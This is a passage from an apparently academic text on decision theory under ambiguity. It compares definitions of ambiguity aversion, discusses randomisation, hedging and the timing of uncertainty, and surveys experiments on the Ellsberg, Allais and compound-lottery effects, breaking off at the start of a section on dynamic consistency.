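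Matching probabilities, which do not depend on u or ψ, offer another test. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) studies people who first turn a bet into a distribution of payoffs and then evaluate that distribution. For preferences based on non-additive probabilities, ambiguity aversion is equivalent to having balanced matching probabilities, meaning that some ordinary probability gives every event at least its matching probability. With two colours, an averse person's matching probabilities for red and black must therefore sum to at most one. In the first row of the table, Clara finds either colour as good as a known 56% chance, since 0.56² is about 0.31. Her matching probabilities sum to 1.12, so she is not averse by this test.

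Van Oosten and Wang show that a comparison based on matching probabilities extends from bets on events to all bets only if the two people have equal utility and weighting functions.

The table applies the competing definitions to the version of Clara who has a single belief of ½ about the composition. For Epstein's definition, it treats draws with known odds as the unambiguous events.

| Definition | Neutral person | Clara |
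|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Stadje | Weights known odds, then averages over states | Neutral |
| Ghirardato and Marinacci | Maximises expected utility | Averse |
| Epstein | Is probabilistically sophisticated | Loving |
| Dean and Ortoleva | Treats subjective odds like known odds | Not averse |

Clara treats her own guess of even odds more favourably than known even odds. Epstein, like Dean and Ortoleva, regards that difference as an attitude to ambiguity, while Laeven and Stadje attribute it to how she weights known odds.

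Laeven and Stadje's definition can be defended because it compares Clara with a copy of herself who differs only in c. Widening her priors from a single belief to the range from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the bet's value from 0.3125 to 0.2875, and only caution about the urn's composition can explain the fall. The definition is therefore useful to an economist who wants to vary this caution while holding u and ψ fixed. But Proposition 4.3 applies to every preference in the theory, so we cannot predict from the label "ambiguity averse" which urn a person will choose.

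The choice of benchmark also affects which bets count as more ambiguous. Jewitt and Mukerji offer two criteria. Under the first, one bet is more ambiguous than another if ambiguity-averse people prefer the other and neutral people are indifferent. With Laeven and Stadje's neutral person, the unknown urn does not meet this criterion, because neutral Clara strictly prefers it. Under the second, a bet is more ambiguous if more averse people require more compensation to switch to it. The unknown urn meets this criterion, because neutral Clara would give up 0.0625 of utility to switch to it, but with priors from 0.45 to 0.55 she would give up only 0.0375, and with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 she would have to receive 0.0375.

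## Mixing odds or mixing payoffs

Clara weights a known probability p by ψ(p) = p² and is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Ellsberg's Urn I. She can hedge by letting a coin decide which bet she holds, or by holding half of each, measured in utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion requires her to like the coin flip at least as much as either bet, and Laeven and Stadje's dual ambiguity aversion requires the same for holding half of each. She can satisfy one axiom and violate the other.

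Let the state be the colour drawn, let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, and let Clara's priors for red run from 0.4 to 0.6. Each bet is riskless once the colour is known, so its value is 0.4, the chance of winning under the worst prior. The coin flip gives her a ½ chance of winning whichever colour is drawn, which she values at ψ(½) = 0.25. The utility mixture gives her utility 0.5 on either colour, so its value is 0.5. She therefore likes the mixture best and the coin flip least.

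The gap depends on ψ. In a state where one bet yields utility a and the other a smaller utility b, the coin flip is worth b + ψ(½)(a − b) and the mixture is worth b + ½(a − b). These are equal for anyone who uses expected utility for known odds, so for them the two axioms impose the same condition on riskless bets.

| Weighting | Priors for red | Red or black | Coin flip | Utility mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
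| ψ(p) = p | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ψ(p) = p² | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ψ(p) = p² | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ψ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The coin flip has the same odds in every state as a bet on Urn II, so neutrality makes the two equally good. In Laeven and Stadje's theory, anyone who prefers Urn II to Urn I must therefore also prefer the coin flip to either bet on Urn I. Clara dislikes the coin in the second row only because she also prefers the unknown urn. The theory allows people to dislike randomising, but not if they also make Ellsberg's choices.

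If the state is instead the number of red balls, from 40 to 60, the bet on red is worth 0.16, less than the coin flip. This pair of bets no longer violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom, though pairs of known-odds lotteries still do.

### A coin before or after the draw

Howard Raiffa proposed the coin in 1961 as an objection to Ellsberg. A person who lets it pick the color to bet on has an even chance of winning with Urn I, whatever the urn contains, and so has no reason to pay extra for Urn II. The usual reply is that this requires commitment, because once the coin has landed on heads, the person holds an ordinary bet on red, with all its ambiguity, and may want to toss again.

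Even a person who must follow the coin might care whether it is tossed before or after the ball is drawn. Take someone with ψ(p) = p and priors from 0.4 to 0.6. If the ball is drawn first, the coin then gives an even chance of winning whichever colour comes out, which is worth 0.5. If the coin is tossed first, heads leaves a bet on red and tails leaves a bet on black, each worth 0.4, so the toss provides no hedge. Clara would want the coin first, because her value is 0.4 in that order and 0.25 with the coin last.

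Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the order of the coin toss and the ball draw does not matter, an axiom called reversal of order. The axiom is harmless for an expected-utility maximiser, because averaging over the coin and the ball gives the same number in either order. An ambiguity-averse person cannot both accept it and judge a coin-first bet by what each side of the coin leads to, because the same bet would then be worth both 0.5 and 0.4. Laeven and Stadje's formula always puts the state first and the known-odds draw second, so it treats any coin as if it were tossed last.

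The effect of randomising may instead depend on when someone fills the urn. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) propose a model in which it depends on how the unknown probabilities come about, and Kota Saito published a related model in 2015. If the urn is full before the toss, the same composition applies after heads and after tails. With 40% red, the person's chance of winning is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5. If someone fills the urn after the toss, the worst case is 40% red after heads and 60% red after tails, which gives a chance of 0.4.

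Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, build a theory on the coin-first order. For each result of the known-odds device, their decision maker values the remaining bet on the urn with a non-additive probability, as in Schmeidler's theory, and then averages these values over the device's results. Schmeidler's formula takes the same two steps in the opposite order. The table shows the values of four bets under both orders for a person with linear utility who gives red and black a weight of 0.4 each.

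| Bet | Urn first | Coin first |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads | $5 | $5 |
| $10 on red | $4 | $4 |
| $10 on heads with red, or tails with black | $5 | $4 |
| On heads, $10 if red and $1 if black; on tails, $0 if red and $9 if black | $5 | $4.10 |

The bet in the third row can be described as a coin toss deciding between a bet on red and a bet on black, which seems to remove ambiguity, or as a draw from the urn deciding between a bet on heads and a bet on tails, which seems to add it. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could reasonably dislike letting an unknown urn decide between two known chances, and in Monet and Vergopoulos's theory this dislike characterises ambiguity aversion. Theories that place the urn before the coin cannot represent this dislike.

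Monet and Vergopoulos regard both orders as plausible and point out that many decision problems do not specify one. Under the order they use, however, the bet in the third row is worse than the bet on heads, even though it gives an even chance of $10 in every state. Their theory therefore violates neutrality and monotonicity, which all the theories built on the five shared conditions assume.

### Whether people want the coin

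Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, measured both attitudes in the same people. In Mannheim, 90 subjects valued bets on a coin, on an urn with ten white and ten yellow balls, and on an urn of 20 balls in unknown proportions. They also valued a "chameleon ticket", which became a bet on yellow from the unknown urn if the coin landed heads and a bet on white if it landed tails. Subjects chose 20 times between each ticket and a sure payment, and the point where they switched gave the ticket's value. Subjects who valued the chameleon ticket above both single-colour tickets count as liking randomisation, and those who valued it below both count as disliking it. The table covers the 88 subjects with transitive choices.

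| Attitude to the coin flip | Prefer the known urn | Neutral | Prefer the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like it | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral | 24 | 23 | 6 |
| Dislike it | 14 | 5 | 2 |

The urn-first order predicts that all 48 people in the first column of numbers will like the coin flip, but only 10 did. The coin-first order predicts neutrality, which fits 24 of them. The other 14 fit neither prediction, although some may be neutral people who made small errors. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that a distaste for complexity or for giving up control may be the explanation. The stakes were also only 10 cents a ticket.

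Another of their tickets tests the dislike that Monet and Vergopoulos describe. A ball from the unknown urn decides whether the subject gets a bet on heads or a sure sum that the subject had valued equally. Monotonicity implies that this ticket is as good as the bet on heads, but 37% of subjects valued it less. The coin-first formula predicts this. With weights of 0.4 and a sure sum worth 0.5, the ticket is worth 0.7 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 if it lands tails, so its average value is 0.45, less than the 0.5 for the bet on heads.

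Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, examined whether subjects understand what the coin does. Each student made one choice with a $10 prize. A bet on white won with a known probability of 49%, while bets on green or yellow depended on a box of 100 balls in unknown proportions. Some students could also choose a coin that would pick green or yellow for them after the monitor had drawn the balls. The coin wins half the time whatever the box contains, so it beats white under every theory that treats the box as the first stage and the coin as the second, with or without probability weighting. Some groups first watched two short videos, one explaining this argument and one pointing out that, once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is again unknown.

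| | White, no coin on offer | White, coin on offer | Coin, when on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The videos contain no new facts about the payoffs, so the rise in coin choices from 26% to 55% means many people had missed the hedge. Choices from a standard description of the urns are therefore unreliable evidence of preferences. Kuzmics and colleagues also conclude that people find ambiguity aversion reasonable on reflection, since white becomes more popular where ambiguity aversion allows it and less popular where it doesn't. The evidence for that is weaker, because the rise from 45% to 58% could be chance and the fall from 37% to 23% is borderline (p = 0.057). The gap between 58% and 23% is clear, but they decided to test it only after seeing the data. About a quarter of the students chose white even with the coin on offer, the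 argument explained, and the knowledge that the coin would land last, which conflicts with the urn-first theories.

Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, varied when the coin was tossed. Each subject named a colour to bet on if the coin landed heads and a colour to bet on if it landed tails. The bet was on one draw from a bag of 24 blue and yellow marbles, for a prize of €5. Naming different colours removes all the ambiguity. One group of 60 decided before the draw, and the coin was tossed after it. For a group of 58, the coin was tossed before the draw. For another group of 60, it was tossed out of sight before the subjects decided.

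About a third hedged when the coin came last, fewer than the half expected from random ticking, and the order made no significant difference. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that reversal of order seems to hold. This is a generous reading, because people who ignore the hedge will also ignore its timing, and a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of this size. The design also did not separate people who dislike hedging from people who are indifferent and tick the first box. When the form listed the colours so that ticking the first box each time gave a hedge, 44% hedged.

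Two related results count against a strong taste for randomising. In Oechssler and Roomets (2019), *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, more than a third of subjects who bet jointly on an ambiguous urn and a coin made choices that the Anscombe–Aumann framework rules out. Calford (2020), *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents*, applied Saito's model to earlier experiments on games and found the data inconsistent with a maximal preference for randomisation.

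### Paying for one task at random

The order of stages also affects how experimenters measure ambiguity aversion. Most ask for several choices and then pay for one, picked by a coin or a die. Suppose a person chooses between the urns once for a bet on red and once for a bet on black, and a coin then picks the choice that counts. Choosing Urn I both times wins with probability ½ whatever colour comes up, so an ambiguity-averse person who looks at the experiment as a whole can do this without facing any ambiguity. *Randomization devices and the elicitation of ambiguity averse preferences* (2015) concludes that such hedging may contaminate the data. Probability weighting doesn't prevent this hedging, because ψ gives any two even chances the same weight.

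Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested how much this matters in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. Winning paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so choosing the known bag meant giving up 20 cents to avoid ambiguity. Of 84 people who picked a colour and made a single choice, 50% chose the known bag. Other groups chose a bag for each colour, and a die decided which choice counted. Only 25% took the known bag both times when the die was rolled after the draw, and 29% when a randomly chosen subject had rolled it beforehand and sealed the results in envelopes.

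If people judged each choice by its consequences, the figure would have stayed near 50% with the sealed envelope. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered each choice separately, while the other half combined them into one problem and ignored the order of events. Random choice would also produce 50% and 25%, but it would make all four patterns of answers equally common, and they were not.

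In a follow-up with 215 people, Baillon and colleagues varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. In Saito's model and in Ke and Zhang's, filling the bag after the random selection should make the hedge useless. Ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower with random payment than without it, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.093), partly because the pandemic ended the sessions early.

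Under Monet and Vergopoulos's order, random payment never distorts choices, which would justify the standard method. The sealed-envelope result suggests that this holds for only some subjects. Paying for every choice doesn't solve the problem, because bets on both colours from one urn then add up to a sure sum. Dominiak and Schnedler paid for every choice but tried to limit this effect by not telling subjects which tickets were still to come. Asking each person for a single choice avoids the problem but gives very little information about how averse each person is.

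### Two ships

Holding half of each bet is an older idea than tossing a coin to choose between them. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli described a merchant, Sempronius, who had goods worth 8,000 ducats overseas, and advised sending them in two ships instead of one. Berger and Eeckhoudt (2021), in *Risk, ambiguity, and the value of diversification*, ask whether ambiguity makes such diversification more valuable.

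Suppose each ship sinks independently with probability p. One ship loses everything with probability p. Two ships lose everything with probability p² and half with probability 2p(1 − p). If W is Sempronius's wealth when nothing sinks, the gain in expected utility from the second ship is

p(1 − p)K, where K = 2u(W − 4000) − u(W − 8000) − u(W).

K is positive if u is strictly concave, so a risk-averse merchant uses two ships. With p = ½ the gain is K/4. Now suppose one expert puts p at ¾ and another at ¼, and Sempronius trusts them equally. The average chance of sinking is still ½, but the gain is 3K/16 under either expert, and therefore also on average. Both ships face the same unknown danger, so they are more likely to sink together than if p were known to be ½, and using two ships protects him less.

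This reduction occurs even without ambiguity aversion. Aversion moves weight towards the expert with the higher p, and its effect depends on where the experts' values of p lie relative to ½, because p(1 − p) is largest at ½.

| Experts' values of p | Gain, equal weights | Gain, worst expert only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.15K | 0.21K |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.1875K | 0.1875K |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.219K | 0.1875K |

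Berger and Eeckhoudt prove that, under α-maxmin expected utility, ambiguity aversion lowers the gain whenever every expert puts p at ½ or more. The first row is more realistic for shipping, and in that row ambiguity aversion raises the gain.

None of this counts against dual ambiguity aversion. The axiom requires that a mixture be no worse than the bets in it, and Sempronius's gain never becomes negative. The axiom also concerns mixtures of utility, whereas K comes entirely from averaging money when utility is curved. If the state records which ships sink, sending everything in the first ship and sending everything in the second are two equally good riskless bets. Their utility mixture has the same expected utility as either bet under every expert's probabilities, so the axiom holds with equality.

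The example does refute the looser idea that more ambiguity aversion always means more diversification. Bets on red and black from one urn do well in opposite states, so the gain from mixing them is 0.5 minus the lowest prior probability, and it grows with ambiguity aversion. The ships do badly under the same expert's estimate of p, so spreading the cargo does not reduce the ambiguity about p.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, Sautua found that people diversify more often, and more persistently, under ambiguity than under risk, as one would expect if mixing payoffs hedges ambiguity. But the extra diversification came from participants who stuck with a status quo gamble when they could not diversify. The major theories of ambiguity do not explain this pattern, so attachment to the status quo may account for part of the extra diversification.

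## What experiments say about the axioms

Multiple priors, variational preferences and the smooth model all assume expected utility for known odds, an assumption that has a long record of failure in the laboratory. Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, asked students in Rotterdam what sure sums they considered as good as various lotteries, and analysed the answers of 70 of them. On average, the students valued a ¼ chance of €10 at €2.99, a ½ chance at €4.54 and a ¾ chance at €6.39.

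Probability weighting explains these three values more simply than the shape of the utility function does. Without weighting, utility would have to curve upward and then downward between €0 and €10, and keep changing direction at higher amounts, because the students also overvalued a ¼ chance of €20 instead of €10 and undervalued a ¾ chance of €30 instead of €20. With linear utility, the three values imply that ψ(¼) is about 0.30, ψ(½) about 0.45 and ψ(¾) about 0.64. This inverse-S shape favours Laeven and Stadje's theory over Dean and Ortoleva's, whose convex weighting could fit the overvalued ¼ chances only with a utility function that curves upward.

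### Do the same people make both choices?

Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, measured 11 kinds of behaviour in 190 students at Brown University. To test for Allais's effect, they found the prize z that made a 10% chance of z plus an 89% chance of $4 as good as a sure $4, and the prize y that made a 10% chance of y as good as an 11% chance of $4. To test for the common-ratio effect, they matched an 80% chance of z to a sure $4, and a 20% chance of y to a 25% chance of $4. Expected utility requires z = y in both tests. On average z exceeded y by 8.7% of the sure $4 in the first test and 10.8% in the second, though the median gap in the first was zero.

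The experimenters measured ambiguity aversion by comparing the value of a bet on a bag of 20 red and 20 black chips with the value of a bet on a bag of 40 chips in unknown proportions. The table shows how many people in each group had z above y.

| Attitude to the unknown bag | Common-ratio effect | Allais's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Averse (about 105 people) | 70% | 54% |
| Neutral (27) | 30% | 33% |
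| Loving (20) | 70% | 45% |

Ambiguity-averse people were thus more likely than neutral people to violate expected utility for known odds. This is evidence against theories that allow Ellsberg's choices but not Allais's, because such theories misdescribe many of the people they were designed for. But people who liked ambiguity showed the common-ratio effect as often as those who disliked it. The pattern in the table may therefore mostly reflect a difference between a small group who calculate expected values and everyone else.

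The size of a person's ambiguity aversion did not predict the size of either effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. Segal's theory predicts a link because the same weighting function produces both, whereas Laeven and Stadje's theory does not, because ψ and c can vary independently.

The 20 people who preferred the unknown bag are a problem for dual ambiguity aversion. Some of them might have a convex ψ, as Clara does, but that is unlikely to explain all such choices. *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* estimates the smooth model for each subject and finds that only 54% were ambiguity averse.

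### Does caution stay constant?

Under variational preferences, an equal gain in utility in every state does not change a person's aversion to ambiguity. Baillon and Placido tested this with an urn of 5 red balls, 5 black balls and 10 that were yellow or green in unknown proportion. Students stated the known probability of winning €30 that they found as good as a bet paying €30 on yellow, and then did the same for a bet paying €30 on yellow or red. Red adds 0.25 to the probability of winning whatever the mix of yellow and green, so the second answer should be 0.25 higher, but on average it was 0.28 higher.

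To test proportional changes in probability, the experimenters removed the red and black balls, which doubles the chance of yellow in every possible composition of the urn. With a set of priors, the matching probability for the full urn should therefore be half that for the smaller urn, but it was 0.03 less than half.

This second result goes against the reason for having an ambiguity index. The variational formula is concave, so halving all utilities must leave a bet with at least half its original value, as when the entropy penalty almost vanished for small stakes. On average, the students showed the opposite pattern. The table classifies them by how their caution changed as their prospects improved.

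| Improvement in every state | Constant caution | Less caution | More caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount | 29 | 31 | 10 |
| In the same proportion | 26 | 34 | 10 |

The average departures are small enough for probability weighting to explain. Suppose a person with ψ(p) = p² and no ambiguity aversion thinks it equally likely that 3 or 7 of the 10 balls are yellow. Their matching probability rises from 0.269 to 0.510 when red is added, although they have no ambiguity aversion that could change. Baillon and Placido therefore counted only departures of more than 5% and dropped the tests most sensitive to weighting. Half of the students counted as neutral towards ambiguity. This may be partly because the experiment paid for one randomly chosen task, a method that Baillon and colleagues showed can conceal ambiguity aversion.

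The results favour a smooth model in which g is neither exponential nor a power function. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, also found that caution falls after equal gains but stays constant after proportional ones, which would fit a power function or the logarithm. Neither result fits an ambiguity index with expected utility for known odds.

### Gains, losses and a way around expected utility

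Many tests of ambiguity theories use two-stage bets, so a subject who violates expected utility when the odds are known may appear to violate an axiom about ambiguity. Stefan Trautmann and Peter Wakker (2018) proposed a method that avoids this problem by never showing subjects a two-stage bet.

1. Take the lottery that a two-stage bet yields in one state, and find a sure sum to replace it. The subject compares two lotteries that both give the best prize with probability 0.2 and the worst with probability 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.6, one gives the original lottery and the other gives a sum of money. The experimenter adjusts the sum until the two are equally good.
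2. Do the same in every other state.
3. Offer the subject an ordinary bet that pays these sums, with no second draw.

Most violations of expected utility involve certainty or very small chances of the best or worst prize. Here both options have the same substantial chances of the best and worst prizes, so expected utility is a reasonable approximation. The subject's answers describe an idealised "twin" who has the same attitude to ambiguity but satisfies expected utility and evaluates each state separately.

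Trautmann and Wakker used the method with 45 students in Tilburg. The students chose between a known and an unknown urn, once for each colour, both for bets that could win €10 and for bets that could lose an amount with the same utility. On average, they chose the known urn 1.49 times out of two for gains and 1.20 times for losses, and the average for losses was not significantly different from ambiguity neutrality. Subtracting 10 units of utility from both outcomes of a bet that wins 10 on red gives a bet that loses 10 on black. Weak certainty independence and Laeven and Stadje's A7 both imply that this subtraction does not affect the choice between urns. Prospect theory allows a difference between gains and losses because it treats them separately, and a smooth model allows one if g has a kink at zero.

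The method tests ambiguity axioms without requiring the theory to describe risk attitudes realistically. Laeven and Stadje instead include ψ in the theory, which is more useful for predicting choices that involve both risk and ambiguity. The method cannot test monotonicity, because a subject who never sees a lottery inside a state cannot violate it.

### Monotonicity across states

Schneider and Schonger (2015) tested monotonicity, under which a person judges each state's lottery by itself. Their "Allais Horse Race" adds an event of unknown probability to Allais's lotteries. The table illustrates this test with the earlier prizes. L pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise.

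| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | L |
| C | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | L |

A person might choose A over B because A pays 100 for certain, and D over C because neither bet offers certainty. But monotonicity makes both choices depend on whether 100 is better than L, so the person cannot strictly prefer both A and D. Laeven and Stadje's theory also excludes these choices because J gives each lottery its own value, although the theory allows Allais's choices. Monotone models could not describe the choices of about half of Schneider and Schonger's subjects. Their later paper, *An Experimental Test of the Anscombe–Aumann Monotonicity Axiom*, reports frequent violations of monotonicity in the laboratory and again among online workers who bet on a natural event.

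Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested monotonicity with the three $10 bets from their coin experiment. The bet on white had a known 49% chance of winning, while the bets on green and yellow had unknown odds. Subjects saw two draws, with replacement, from the urn with unknown odds before betting, and had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result.

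The two mixed results, green then yellow and yellow then green, are equally likely whatever the urn contains. Someone who bets on green after one and yellow after the other therefore wins half of the time on average, compared with 49% for white. So betting on white after both mixed results gives a lower chance of winning in every state with both colours present. Similar arguments rule out betting on white after any two of the four results.

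Of 27 subjects, 18 chose a plan that these arguments rule out. The most common, chosen by 13, was to follow the draws when they agreed and bet on white when they didn't. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing such a plan is 46% to 83%), and the mistake costs little. The most common plan lowers the chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, or five cents. The subjects may also have missed the hedge, as many did when Kuzmics and colleagues offered a coin. But 15 of the 17 who chose white after both mixed results said they would also choose it without seeing any draws, so their reasons may be the same as in Ellsberg's original problem.

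A design by Yang and Yao (2017), which Kuzmics and colleagues describe, makes the known urn the riskier one. A person chooses an urn, and two balls are drawn from it with replacement. The person wins one prize if the first ball is white and another equal prize if the second is red. If r is the share of red balls, the average number of prizes is (1 − r) + r = 1 whatever the urn contains. The chances of winning two prizes and of winning none are both r(1 − r), which is highest when r is one half, as in the known urn. A risk-averse person should therefore choose the unknown urn, yet between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the treatment, violated the predictions of subjective expected utility. Jabarian (2022) also found that people avoid ambiguity even when the known odds are objectively worse.

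Sharma and Vadovic (2010), in *Axiom of Monotonicity*, observed no violations when the states were easy to formulate and significant violations when they were more obscure. Whether a violation counts against the axiom as a standard of rationality depends on whether it is a mistake. The plans in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment look like mistakes, because simple arithmetic shows that another plan is better, and a person who saw this would probably change. But someone who chooses A and D in the horse race can defend the value they place on certainty, as Allais did, so their choices are an objection to monotonicity as a norm as well as a failure of prediction.

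### Machina's reflection example

Machina's example uses the urn with ten balls marked 1 or 2 and ten marked 3 or 4. It includes the earlier spread and packed bets and their mirror images.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | $50 | $100 | $50 | $0 |
| Packed | $50 | $50 | $100 | $0 |
| Spread, reflected | $0 | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| Packed, reflected | $0 | $100 | $50 | $50 |

Since the person has the same information about both halves of the urn, a preference for the packed bet should carry over to its reflection. Theories that add up layers of payoffs, such as Schmeidler's and Choquet rank-dependent utility, imply otherwise. In each pair, the bets differ only in whether the $100 is on 2 or on 3, so under these theories someone who would rather have it on 3 must choose the packed bet in the first pair and the spread bet in the second. Olivier L'Haridon and Lætitia Placido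 tested the example in 2010, and more than 70% of their subjects violated this implication. Most of those subjects preferred the packed bet in both pairs.

That preference also troubles theories that don't add up layers. Let v be the utility of $50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and let q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of drawing 2 and 3. The expected utility of the packed bet is v/2 + q₃, and that of its reflection is v/2 + q₂. The spread bet has expected utility

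v/2 + vq₃ + (1 − v)q₂,

which is the same, under every prior, as a lottery that gives the packed bet with probability v and its reflection with probability 1 − v. Those two bets are equally good by symmetry. Uncertainty aversion therefore makes the spread bet at least as good as the packed one. This rules out the common choice for maxmin expected utility, variational preferences and the smooth model with concave g.

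Laeven and Stadje's theory does no better if it uses an entropy penalty and beliefs that treat the numbers symmetrically. In a given composition, the packed bet is worth vψ(½ + q₃) + (1 − v)ψ(q₃), and the spread bet is worth the same with ψ(q₂) in place of ψ(q₃). Both terms of the packed bet rise and fall together, so its value varies more across compositions, and a cautious person never strictly prefers it, whatever the shape of ψ. In this example, the theory can explain a strict preference only for the spread bet, which fewer people chose.

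### Ambiguity and compound lotteries

If people treat an urn of unknown composition as a lottery over possible urns, anyone who avoids that urn should also dislike a two-stage lottery with known odds. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns of ten balls. The first held five red and five black balls, and the second had an unknown composition. In the third, the number of red balls was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. The overall chance of winning is one half in the first, third and fourth urns.

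The table shows what three people would pay for a $2 bet on each of those urns, if money has linear utility. The last row applies a smooth model with g(x) = √x to known odds, an extension that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji did not propose.

| | Five and five | Any number, equally likely | All red or all black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Stadje, ψ(p) = p² | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Segal, ψ(p) = p² | $0.50 | $0.34 | $0.50 |
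| Smooth model applied to known odds | $1.00 | $0.83 | $0.50 |

Laeven and Stadje's theory gives equal values because neutrality makes only the final odds matter. Maxmin expected utility and variational preferences do the same.

Halevy asked 104 people at the University of British Columbia for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and another 38 did the same with $20 prizes. Of these 142 people, 23 gave the same price to all three known-odds urns, and 22 of those were neutral about the unknown urn. The other 119 gave them different prices, and 113 of those were not neutral about the unknown urn. The people who were not neutral divided about equally between a pattern like Segal's and one like the last row. Halevy concluded that a descriptive theory of ambiguity aversion must also explain why people fail to multiply probabilities.

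Dean and Ortoleva found a similar link. In their sample, 90% of ambiguity-averse people valued a compound bag below a simple one, compared with 4% of neutral people. But *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) reports a much weaker link among 115 students in Paris, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. Most ambiguity-neutral students did not reduce compound lotteries to simple ones. Of all the students who did, almost a quarter were not ambiguity-neutral, and all of these were engineering students.

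In a study of 94 students, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido varied the chance of winning €50. Students valued compound lotteries below simple ones by about €0.36 when the chance was 1/12, €1.21 when it was 1/2 and €2.23 when it was 11/12. Halevy's test used only even odds, so it could not detect this variation.

The strength of the link bears on whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Failing to multiply known probabilities looks like an error, so if only people who make that error dislike ambiguity, their dislike is suspect too. The engineers' results weaken this argument, because the engineers were good at probability and some reduced compound lotteries correctly but still cared about ambiguity. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* supports the same conclusion. When known compound probabilities were simple enough, most subjects reduced them but were still not neutral about ambiguity. The link was much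 stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective. People who reduce known compound probabilities but are not neutral about ambiguity fit multiple priors, the smooth model as originally proposed, and Laeven and Stadje's theory, but not Segal's.

### Fitting several theories to the same choices

A test of one axiom can reject a theory without showing that another predicts better. David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv (2014) compared theories by having subjects repeatedly divide a budget among three assets, each of which paid only if its colour came up. One colour had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities. Subjects' choices varied a great deal, but they tended strongly to buy equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets.

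A set of priors explains this tendency easily. Suppose a person's priors for each ambiguous colour run from ¼ to 5/12. Equal holdings pay the same whichever ambiguous colour comes up, and this person keeps them equal as long as one asset costs between 0.6 and 1.67 times as much as the other. Under the smooth model, ambiguity has no effect on small departures from equal holdings, so someone with symmetric beliefs holds exactly equal amounts only when the prices are equal.

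John Hey and co-authors (2010) reached a similar conclusion using a transparent bingo blower, in which subjects could see the balls tumbling but could not count them. They judged theories partly by how well they predicted choices not used to fit them, and simple rules such as maxmin expected utility did better than more elaborate ones. Using Epstein's hedge between two urns, Cubitt and colleagues found more support for the smooth model among subjects who cared about ambiguity. These results conflict, but they come from different tasks. Equal holdings in a portfolio task fit multiple priors, but subjects may choose them simply as a rule of thumb.

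*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2019) compared two explanations of choices between lotteries with known odds. One was probability weighting, and the other was choice-set dependence, in which the value of a lottery depends on the alternatives. Subjects made Allais-type choices, and the experiment varied which payoffs of the two lotteries occurred together. Both explanations contributed to the choices. The evidence for probability weighting supports the rank-dependent theories, but the evidence for choice-set dependence is a problem for all of the theories here, since they value each bet independently of the alternatives.

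## Planning over time and the case for a single probability

The theories so far value each bet once, before any uncertainty resolves. But many decisions are made in sequence, with new information arriving between choices, and ambiguity aversion can then make a person abandon a plan they made earlier.

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows this. Ben, the worst-case bettor from the Expected Shortfall example, thinks any split between black and yellow is possible. He values a bet that pays $100 on "black or yellow" at $66.67, because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3, and the same bet on "red or yellow" at $33.33, because its chance could be as low as 1/3. He therefore chooses "black or yellow".

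Someone then draws a ball and tells Ben that it isn't yellow. If the urn contains k black balls, the ball is now red with probability 30/(30 + k), which is 1/3 if there are 60 black balls and 1 if there are none. After updating every prior in this way, Ben values red at $33.33 and black at $0, so he now wants the bet that he turned down.

Dynamic consistency requires a person to carry out the plan that seemed best beforehand. Consequentialism requires a choice to depend only on what can still happen, not on missed prizes or earlier decisions. Ben satisfies consequentialism but violates dynamic consistency.

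A different updating rule would not make a consequentialist with Ellsberg's preferences dynamically consistent. Ellsberg's choices are red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Once a person knows that the ball isn't yellow, both pairs reduce to red against black. A consequentialist makes the same choice in both cases, so whichever colour the person picks, the choice contradicts one of the two earlier preferences.

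### The single-probability position

Someone with a single probability P never faces this problem. For any event E, expected utility splits into two parts:

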